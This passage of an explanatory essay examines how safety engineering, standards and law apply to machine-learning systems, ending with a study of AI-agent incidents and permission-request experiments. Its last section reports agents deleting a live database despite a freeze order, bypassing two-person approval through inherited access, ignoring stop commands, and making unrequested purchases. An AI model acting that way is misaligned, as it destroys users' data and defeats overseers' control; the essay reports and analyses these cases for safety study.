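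Designers can verify a crude guard but not a sophisticated one, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose using both, as nuclear power stations do. A reactor has an ordinary control system, a limitation system that corrects the plant when it drifts towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to the highest standard. The limitation system doesn't have to be perfect, because it only has to make expensive shutdowns rare.

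In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system with its own sensors, which treats every object as something to avoid. Suppose the main system classifies a box on the road as cardboard and prepares to drive over it. Without the middle system, the emergency radar would trigger violent braking at the last moment. The middle system changes lanes early, and if it fails to, the radar can still trigger the brakes. The company only has to claim that the middle system reduces how often the emergency brakes come on, which it can check by counting, and not that the middle system is safe.

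This is a sensible design, but it moves the difficulty to the last layer. Shutting down a reactor covers nearly every hazard, but braking does not do the same for a car in fast traffic. If the radar can't detect a hazard, protection depends entirely on the two learned layers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having several simple guards for different conditions, with a detector that picks the right one. That detector would probably also be a learned component, but with a much easier task.

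Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing how perception works. Most systems start from each new image and work out what is in it. A system could instead predict what its sensors should show next, and investigate when the prediction fails. If a car it has been following vanishes, the system could assume that something is hiding the car, such as a white lorry against a pale sky, and slow down. This could catch some errors that a frame-by-frame detector misses. The approach remains a research proposal, and they rate the assurance for such a system as modest at best.

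The guard approach is therefore good evidence for the practice claim where a conventional sensor can measure what matters, such as position, temperature or pressure. It is weaker evidence where the system must detect pedestrians, and a city street has no equivalent of the fence around the drone's airspace.

### Hazard analysis without looking inside

Some established methods don't require anyone to understand the component. Leveson later developed one of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA. It treats an accident as a failure of control and starts from the commands in a system, whoever or whatever gives them. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. For each command, they then ask how it could lead to harm. STPA has four standard ways, which can be applied to SMIRK's command to brake:

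| How the command could be unsafe | Example for "brake" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The car brakes for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes when it no longer has room to stop |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car releases the brakes because the detector has lost the pedestrian for half a second |

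The analysts then look for how each of these could happen. The cause could be a missed detection, but it could also be a driver pressing the accelerator or a manager who has switched the system off after complaints. The last row also leads to a useful requirement that the car keep braking for some time after it stops detecting a person. An engineer can write that rule in conventional code without knowing why the network stopped detecting the person.

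The same questions might have helped with the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman while pulling over. An analyst who asked when pulling over would be dangerous could have thought of a person under the car without knowing anything about neural networks. But this is hindsight, and nobody can tell whether a real team would have thought of it.

There is some evidence that STPA works for learned systems. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a team led by Jatho applied it to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. The hazards came from how organisations used the systems, so a test of the component's accuracy would have missed them.

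Other methods need some additions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that analysts of AI systems may have to ask what would happen if an output "is a lie" or "is biased", as well as what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a longer list of questions for each point where a person and an AI system exchange information. The questions include whether the system's answer changes when someone enters the same input twice, and whether it changes a lot after a small change in the input. They apply the questions to an imaginary AI system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If its recommendation keeps changing, a busy controller may stop looking at it, or may accept it without understanding it. Both reactions also appear in the earlier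 evidence on checking. The example is only an illustration, so we don't know how many real hazards the questions would find.

Hazard analysis is thus the part of established practice that carries over best, but it lists what must not happen without estimating how often it will. Engineers can use STPA to identify a missed pedestrian as a hazard, but they still need testing to find out whether the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand or one in a million.

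### Proofs written by AI

While learned components remain hard to verify, AI is making it easier to verify conventional software. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, with another program checking every step of the proof. Such a proof could guarantee, for example, that a program never crashes because of a memory error, whatever input it receives. Few engineers have written these proofs because they take so much work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write such proofs, which should greatly reduce the work.

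The proof checker is also a good example of a guard. Nobody can fully inspect the learned model that writes the proof, but nobody has to trust it, because the checker is conventional software that rejects any proof with a faulty step. The checker also doesn't rely on a camera that fog could obscure. When a learned component's output can be checked this completely, its opacity hardly matters.

Proofs that are easy to produce should help with the architecture that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, because its guards are conventional programs. A company could prove that its guard brakes whenever the car's map of its surroundings shows a person in the way, but not that the map shows every person. That depends on perception, and nobody has yet specified what a person looks like.

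Even for conventional code, a proof only shows that the program does what the specification says. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that much of what people need from software never gets into the specification, because it seems too obvious to mention or because only experienced staff know it. Boeing's engineers could have proved that MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, pushed the nose down under its three specified conditions, but that would not have shown that the aircraft was safe. Shaw proposes that engineers decide how much confidence each important property needs, then choose the cheapest combination of proofs, tests and reviews that provides it. She would treat learned components the same way, but with claims about probability instead of correctness.

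Shaw also warns against checking the code but not the data it uses. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its code in February, and the code had run well for months. Similarly, a retrained network reaches a car as a file of numbers, often with no change to the program that uses it. Every proof about that program would still be valid even if the new network were worse at recognising cyclists.

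## What do safety standards and laws require of learned components?

Safety rules for conventional software mostly apply to the program, so standards bodies and regulators have had to decide how to treat the parameters that training produces. Some keep the old rules, some extend them, and some write separate rules for AI. The practice claim is strongest where the old rules still work and weakest where new ones are needed.

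Standards are voluntary documents that experts agree on through bodies such as ISO and IEC, but regulators often accept them as a way to comply with the law. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Document | Subject | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Old rule | In use |
| ISO 26262 | Electronic systems in cars | Old rule | In use |
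| DO-178C | Software in aircraft | Old rule | In use |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in cars when nothing has broken | Extension | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and safety functions | Extension | Published in January 2024, as guidance only |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Extension | Published in December 2024 |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Medical devices with AI | Extension | Final since December 2024 |
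| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements to follow TR 5469 | Extension | Draft |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aviation | Extension | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including industrial robots | Extension | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | AI in aviation | Separate rule within aviation law | Proposal, comments closed in March 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in many industries | Separate rule | Apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |

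### What the old rules assume

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that aviation standards assume engineers can specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace it and verify it with deterministic tests. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are based on much the same assumption. A reviewer who picks a line of code should be able to find the requirement it serves and the test that checks it. IEC 61508 barely mentions AI, but its 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three higher safety integrity levels.

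Engineers also measure code coverage, which is how much of a program their tests have exercised. Take a conventional rule that a car brakes if the radar predicts a collision and the camera system reports a pedestrian or a cyclist. A single test in which the car brakes can run every line, which gives full statement coverage. Adding a test in which it doesn't brake gives full decision coverage, because the tests have now produced both outcomes. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage or MC/DC, also requires engineers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests:

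| Test | Collision predicted | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the predicted collision, tests 1 and 3 only in the pedestrian, and tests 3 and 4 only in the cyclist. If a programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the car would brake only when a pedestrian and a cyclist were both present. A test with both present would still pass, but test 1 would fail. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the idea as testing every factor that contributes to a choice.

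At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C requires MC/DC. It requires decision coverage at level B, statement coverage at level C and no code coverage at level D. The car industry's letters run the other way, with D the strictest. When the tests leave a line unrun, engineers have to find out whether they forgot a test, forgot a requirement or wrote code that nobody needs. Coverage is therefore one of their main ways to find unintended behaviour.

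### Full coverage of a network that misses a pedestrian

Imagine a tiny network that recognises pedestrians from two measurements, an object's contrast with the background (*c*, from 0 to 1) and its height in metres (*h*). The program multiplies each measurement by a number, adds the results and a third number, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. Training sets the three numbers. Suppose that one round of training gives the score 2*c* + *h* − 3 and another gives *c* + 2*h* − 2.5:

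| Object | *c* | *h* | Score of first network | Score of second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in daylight | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Traffic cone | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Adult at dusk | 0.4 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 1.5 |

Both networks give the right answer if an engineer tests only the daylight adult and the cone. Those two tests run every line and produce both outcomes, and they also achieve full MC/DC because the program has only one condition. But the first network misses the adult at dusk. The coverage figure is the same for both networks because they share the same program and differ only in the numbers.

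Larger networks repeat this arithmetic with millions of numbers and may contain hardly any visible decisions. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) quotes earlier research in which one randomly picked input did so. It concludes that engineers can still meet DO-178C's code coverage objectives, but that the result generally doesn't represent what the network does. DO-178C also requires tests to cover the written requirements, which is impossible for requirements that exist only as a trained model.

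Researchers have designed coverage measures for neural networks to replace those used for conventional code. Neuron coverage counts the units in a network that at least one test activates, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares it to statement coverage. Another measure adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) by requiring tests in which each unit independently affects the units in the next layer. The overview suggests that certifiers are more likely to adopt such measures because they resemble familiar ones.

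Covering a neural network's units may only superficially resemble covering the conditions in ordinary code. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is trivial for units that respond smoothly, because they have no separate cases to cover, and intractable for units that switch on and off, because they can produce too many cases to test. A condition in ordinary code also has a meaning, such as "cyclist", but engineers can't make a network's unit stand for anything in particular. Covering every unit may therefore reveal little about which situations the network can handle.

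The same paper proposes covering the data instead. If engineers describe a street scene by ten features, such as weather and road type, with three possible values each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. They may be unable to collect images of every combination, but they could make sure that each of the 405 possible pairs of values appears in at least one image. This is more useful for a pedestrian detector, though it covers only the features the engineers listed.

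### The FAA keeps its regulations but not its software guidance

US aviation regulations mostly state the results a design must achieve. An aircraft's designer must show that each system performs its intended function and must reduce the risk from any failure to an acceptable level. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for learned components. But it calls the existing guidance for software and complex hardware "not adequate", because engineers can't trace a network's parameters back to higher-level requirements. They may also be unable to identify all the ways the network could behave abnormally, which makes failure analysis difficult.

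The practice claim therefore holds for the regulations, partly because they are so general, but not for the methods engineers use to meet them. The roadmap suggests extensive stress testing as one way to fill this gap, but stress testing is subject to the limits of testing discussed earlier.

The FAA wants its staff and industry to treat problems in how people and automation work together as automation problems rather than AI problems, unless AI adds a risk that other automation might not have. This is close to Kaliardos's position. The agency also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Every new version of a learned component must go through safety assurance, while a component that keeps learning may need new regulations, such as a requirement for repeated certification.

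The first projects have been modest. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing on how this evidence would satisfy the regulations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the project demonstrated that existing processes can handle a learned component.

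This is good evidence for the practice claim, but the case was an easy one. The function was at level D, where DO-178C requires no code coverage, and the pilot could ignore the advice. The network also replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers could presumably check its answers against the algorithm's. They couldn't check a network that interprets street images this way, because no algorithm gives the right answer for every such image.

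### Europe adds rules for the learning

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has tried to write the missing guidance before approving many products. Its main addition is learning assurance, the work of building confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and checking it, so the diagram becomes a W.

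The additional work covers much of what the old standards leave out. Developers must document where the data came from and show that it suits the operating domain. They must test the model on separate data, measure how it responds to small changes in its inputs, and quantify how well it should perform on new inputs. They must also show that the model behaves the same after they move it from the training computers to the aircraft.

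EASA initially accepts learned components only below the two most critical levels, A and B. The planned international standard, ED-324, has the same limit in its first version because the experts have not agreed on what to require at the higher levels. A rough calculation suggests that the limit falls where testing can no longer replace an understanding of the design. Aviation authorities want major failures, associated with level C, to happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would complete in one year. For hazardous failures, associated with level B, the target is once in 10 million hours, and the same fleet would need a century. The calculation is only an illustration, because certifiers don't normally assign such rates to software itself.

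EASA and the FAA both help prepare ED-324, but the FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a component and too little on the finished component. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties of the trained model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

Aviation has long experience showing that careful development produces reliable conventional software, but it has no comparable record for the careful training of neural networks. Evidence from measuring the finished network avoids this problem, but at the higher levels it would require an impossible amount of testing.

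The standard is also late. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting documents. EASA had worried that the standard would not be ready in time for the agency's own rules.

Those rules are only partly written. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI that assists people (level 1) or works with them under their oversight (level 2). It applies to supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, 2025, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*). As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal, and a second proposal was to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

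In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on systems that learn by trial and error and on level 3 (advanced automation), in which the person may be elsewhere or absent. The argument that AI is "just more automation" because a pilot remains in command does not apply at that level.

Researchers have reached similar conclusions about the need for new rules. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the gap in DO-178 to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

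### Cars that fail without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards that malfunctions cause. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, such as a working camera missing a pedestrian when it faces a low sun. It sorts driving situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for situations that are both unsafe and unknown, then change the design or restrict the operating domain to make them safe. They can never find every unknown situation, so they also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

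Conventional systems also needed the extension that ISO 21448 provides. A radar braking system with hand-written rules can mistake a metal bridge for an obstacle and brake while working exactly as its designers specified. The car industry found a common category for such failures in sensors, rules and networks, which is modest evidence that learned components fail in the ways automated systems already do. But the standard's guidance is general. Borg and colleagues, who built the SMIRK braking system partly to try it out, found that engineers still have to work out the details for each system.

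ISO/PAS 8800 supplies some of those details for AI in road vehicles, including how to collect and check training data. It builds on the older standard, ISO 26262, and a draft from ISO has sections on applying that standard to AI systems and on how the work fits into the safety of the whole vehicle. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard.

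ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers electronic safety systems in general and describes three uses of AI. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, protect AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function, or use AI to design safety functions. The guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend is the second use, and an AI system that writes proofs about a guard's code would be an example of the third. TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing safety standards and the second only with additional methods, while no adequate methods are known for the third. By this scheme, the practice claim is true of only some learned components.

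TR 5469 describes methods but requires nothing. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for companies to use alongside the existing standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards body DIN. The comment period for ISO/IEC's draft of the third part of TS 22440, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. The National Academies expect TS 22440 to become the foundation for later standards on cars, machines and industrial plants. They also conclude that the guidance available so far can't meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems.

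### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have to deal with retrained systems more often than aviation regulators do. A company with an AI system for reading mammograms may want to retrain it every few months, as hospitals buy new scanners. Under ordinary US rules, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve planned changes along with the device, and the FDA published its final guidance on such changes for AI in December 2024.

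The company submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the mammogram reader, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, specify where the images will come from, and set the accuracy that each new version must reach. If a version passes, the company can release it without another application. Otherwise, the company must keep the old version or go back to the FDA. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so the company couldn't use this plan to add lung disease detection.

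The result depends on choosing the right tests. Suppose that the company tests each version on 1,000 cancers, of which 950 are common types and 50 are rare:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Common cancers found | 855 of 950 (90%) | 874 of 950 (92%) |
| Rare cancers found | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All cancers found | 895 of 1,000 | 899 of 1,000 |

If the plan requires only that the total doesn't fall, the new version passes, although it now misses half of the rare cancers. A separate minimum for rare cancers would block that version. But the company and the FDA would have to identify that group beforehand, and 50 cases may be too few to detect a smaller decline.

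This is one of the best examples of a regulator extending its practice to fit machine learning. The FDA still examines evidence before the device reaches patients, but it approves a procedure for changing the device as well as the device itself. Congress gave it this power for medical devices in general, not only for AI. However, the approach requires the company to control the changes. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without the application owner's say. A hospital supplier that relies on such a model can't promise to test an update before its release.

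### What EU law adds

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which extends an older law, lets manufacturers assess the safety of most machines themselves. From January 2027, however, an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as a vision system that adjusts itself in use and stops a robot arm when a worker comes near. The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, and record data about its safety decisions.

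The term "self-evolving" may not cover a network whose training ended before the sale, which in the FAA's terms is learned but no longer learning. A manufacturer could argue that such a network doesn't evolve, and a regulator could reply that its behaviour evolved during training. The interpretation matters because a fixed network still has most of the difficulties with coverage and traceability.

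The EU's AI Act is a separate law that applies across industries. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by product-specific EU safety laws.

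For aircraft and cars, the AI Act works mostly indirectly, by requiring regulators to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for those industries. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the agency's rulemaking task, lists this as the task's first objective. The Act's requirements therefore reach aircraft makers through aviation law. Existing regulators stay in charge, which favours the practice claim, but they need new rules to do the job.

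### Can people provide the oversight that the law requires?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

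Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, objects to relying on requirements for human oversight. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that people can't do what most of them require. People follow wrong advice and override correct advice, and they often can't tell which is which. The paper also argues that promising oversight makes it easier to justify a faulty program and moves the blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who uses it.

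Suppose a program gets five in every 1,000 decisions wrong, which an agency considers too many. The agency approves it anyway, because it assumes that employees will catch 90% of the errors, leaving one wrong decision in every 2,000. If they catch only 40%, three in every 1,000 decisions will be wrong, six times as many as the agency expected.

Defenders of oversight can reply that three errors are still fewer than five. Both sides are right about the numbers but make different comparisons. Oversight is better than running the same program unsupervised, as long as employees don't overrule too many correct decisions, but it does harm if the agency would otherwise have rejected the program.

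Another reply is that the law can require the conditions under which oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four: the person must have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control, and suitable intentions. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses the first two fairly directly. But an employee with a stop button and a clear display may still have only 20 seconds for each decision, and the developer can't change that limit. The Act does require the organisation using the system to assign trained people with the necessary authority and support.

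Awareness alone is a weak remedy. In the trial Sánchez describes, a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on developers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research, so that what counts as adequate can change with the evidence.

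Green doesn't want to abandon human involvement. He would require an agency to justify using the program at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Some safety regulators already ask similar questions. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. The National Academies observe that machine learning in medical imaging and diagnosis commonly advises a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient's safety. They add that this generally conflicts with the approach to many safety-critical systems, whose developers must demonstrate safety before use without counting on a person to step in.

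Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, in courts and welfare offices, where experts may disagree about the right answer, whereas a pilot or machine operator often finds out quickly when the automation is wrong. His objection should still apply to physical automation, because it doesn't depend on machine learning. Bainbridge made a similar point about process plants in 1983, and a law requiring operators to supervise a conventional controller would have the same problem.

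### The 737 MAX passed certification

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS, the software that repeatedly pushed their noses down, was conventional code with a short rule for when to act. Engineers could read it, trace it and cover it with tests, and it did what its designers had specified.

The mistake was in the safety assessment. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It put an unwanted activation in normal flight in the less severe category of major, rather than hazardous or catastrophic, and let MCAS rely on a single sensor. In choosing that category, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

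Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator, but the NTSB reported in 2019 that the tests reproduced the unwanted movement of the tail without the sensor failure that could cause it. The pilots in the simulator therefore didn't get the other warnings that such a failure produces. The crews of both aircraft that crashed faced several alerts at once, including one for a stall.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots could respond too slowly. The US House transportation committee found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed a response within four seconds.

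Requirements tracing also failed. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to alert the crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the delivered software turned the alert on only if the airline had bought an optional display. As a result, the alert didn't work on most of the aircraft. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and the company planned to fix it in a later update.

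Readable code and a long-established process don't guarantee a safe aircraft, so it would be unfair to reject learned components for falling short of a process that never fails. But the crashes don't show that the existing process would work for a neural network. Investigators could identify the faulty assumptions because Boeing had documented so much, and engineers could then change the rule and check the new one.

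The NTSB recommended that Boeing test how pilots respond when they get all the alerts that a real failure would produce. Regulators could require the same test for a learned component, because testers can make a network fail in a simulator and time the pilot's response without understanding the network's parameters.

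## Does the comparison hold for AI agents built on language models?

Boeing could have tested how pilots responded to a failed MCAS because MCAS had only one function, moving the tail. An AI agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal a user has set, has no such short list of functions. Most agents now run on a language model, a network trained on text. Its output can include commands for other programs. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, the agent reads files, edits the code and runs the tests, repeating these steps until the tests pass. It sometimes works for hours while the programmer occasionally checks on it. This is supervisory control, so Bainbridge's warnings about the supervisor's job should apply.

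### 695 reported incidents

Public databases of AI incidents give some idea of what goes wrong. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) used two of these databases to study failures between agents and people. They searched 3,754 records for any that mentioned one of 98 agent products, had a tag marking agents, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing 29 duplicates from the 979 matches, they excluded 135 records that weren't about an agent, 52 with no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 types of failure.

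Two of the researchers independently classified the same 139 incidents to check that the types were clear. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 types. Both researchers had helped write the definitions, so outsiders might agree less often.

The researchers also divided the incidents by autonomy. It was low in 453, where the user took part in each step, and high in the other 242, where the agent worked alone between the points where a person was involved. Agreement on this division was 0.95. All 12 types occurred at both levels, though an incident could belong to several types.

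The counts cover only reported failures, so they don't measure how often failures happen. Journalists prefer severe or strange cases, and companies rarely publish failures that they catch themselves. The researchers also checked 280 of the records that the search had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing types.

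The definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, smart speakers and Tesla's Autopilot, so some of the similarity to older automation results from which systems were included in the sample.

### Matching the types to older failures

Wang and colleagues cite the older research on mode errors and automation surprise, but they don't match their types to it one by one. The last column of this table does so:

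| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Nearest older equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | Mode confusion |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Complacency, automation bias |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | Failed handover |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | Failed handover |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Failed handover, in part |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | Complacency and lost skill, in part |
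| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | None |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | None |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | None |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | None |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | None |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | None |

Some types of automation failure also occur in AI agents. One user asked an agent to tidy a desktop but couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. This is mode confusion in the broad sense, since the user knew that the agent was running but not what it was doing. Another agent wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nobody noticed, and more than 170 applications shipped with the flaw.

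The handover failures are also familiar. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. More than 200 emails were gone by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. She did her part of the handover, but the controls didn't respond. Another agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Most drivers in simulators took over faster than that, but they were responding to an alert or a visible hazard. To intervene in time, the agent's user would have had to be reading the commands as they ran and understand what they did.

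Some types of agent failure have no match in ordinary automation. People can mistake an agent for a person, which doesn't happen with an autopilot. Customers of the coding tool Cursor took its support agent, "Sam", for a human representative when it cited a policy that didn't exist. Another type is unclear provenance, which means that people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it. Endsley had this worry about fluent chatbots. A third is a boundary violation, in which an agent does more than the user asked. For instance, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

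Behavioural drift builds up with repeated use. Over three weeks, customers persuaded an agent running an office vending business to cut its prices to zero and give away stock, until the business went broke. Overextended authority means permission given for one purpose carries over to another. The remaining type, no effective repair, already exists in automation, since a launched missile can't be recalled. But it describes the harm that follows a failure, not an error by a person or a machine.

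Whether the failures match depends on how broadly we apply the older terms. "Automation surprise", for example, could cover the egg purchase, since the journalist didn't expect it. But when an autopilot surprises its pilot, it is using a function its designers built in, whereas Operator had no built-in function for buying eggs.

### Replit and Kiro

It may be more useful to ask whether established precautions would have prevented a failure. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live production database after the company's founder had told it to make no changes (a "freeze"). The agent then reported that it had acted without permission.

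Conventional programs also delete databases by mistake, but they don't receive an instruction in plain English, act against it and then describe the violation correctly. This part of the incident counts against the claim that machine-learning components fail in the ways automated systems already do. Still, an ordinary precaution would have protected the data. If the founder's system had withdrawn the agent's permission to alter the database during the freeze, the data would have survived whatever the model produced. A typed instruction doesn't give that protection, because the model processes it as more text, which may or may not determine what the agent does next.

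In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, assigned a bug to the company's Kiro agent. According to Wang and colleagues, who relied on an incident database, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, so it bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. This was at least the second such disruption within a few months, and AWS tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

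Much of the Kiro outage fits the comparison with ordinary automation. A faulty script run from the engineer's account could have done the same damage, and the usual remedy would be to give the agent its own account with narrower access. But a script deletes an environment only if someone writes that step into it, and a reviewer can find the step before the script runs. Kiro was asked only to fix a bug, so reviewing its assignment would not have revealed that it would delete the environment.

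Wang and colleagues conclude that the form a failure takes depends less on the model than on how the company sets up the agent: how much it does between contacts with a person, and whether anyone can undo the result. If Operator had only been able to report back, the journalist would have received a list of egg prices. This supports the interaction claim, which doesn't depend on what is inside the machine. But the incident reports are a limited test of that claim because they rarely record how many actions the agent took after the last human input or whether it had to ask for approval.

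### Do people read the permission requests?

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so the high rate isn't proof of complacency. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they do object to some kinds of request. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission requests switched off.

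An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This closely resembles the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, in which people busy with other tasks missed the failures of a routine that had been consistently reliable.

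The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They also weren't working on their own projects, so, like the technician at the chemical plant, they had little to lose from a bad approval. Programmers might be more careful with their own code.

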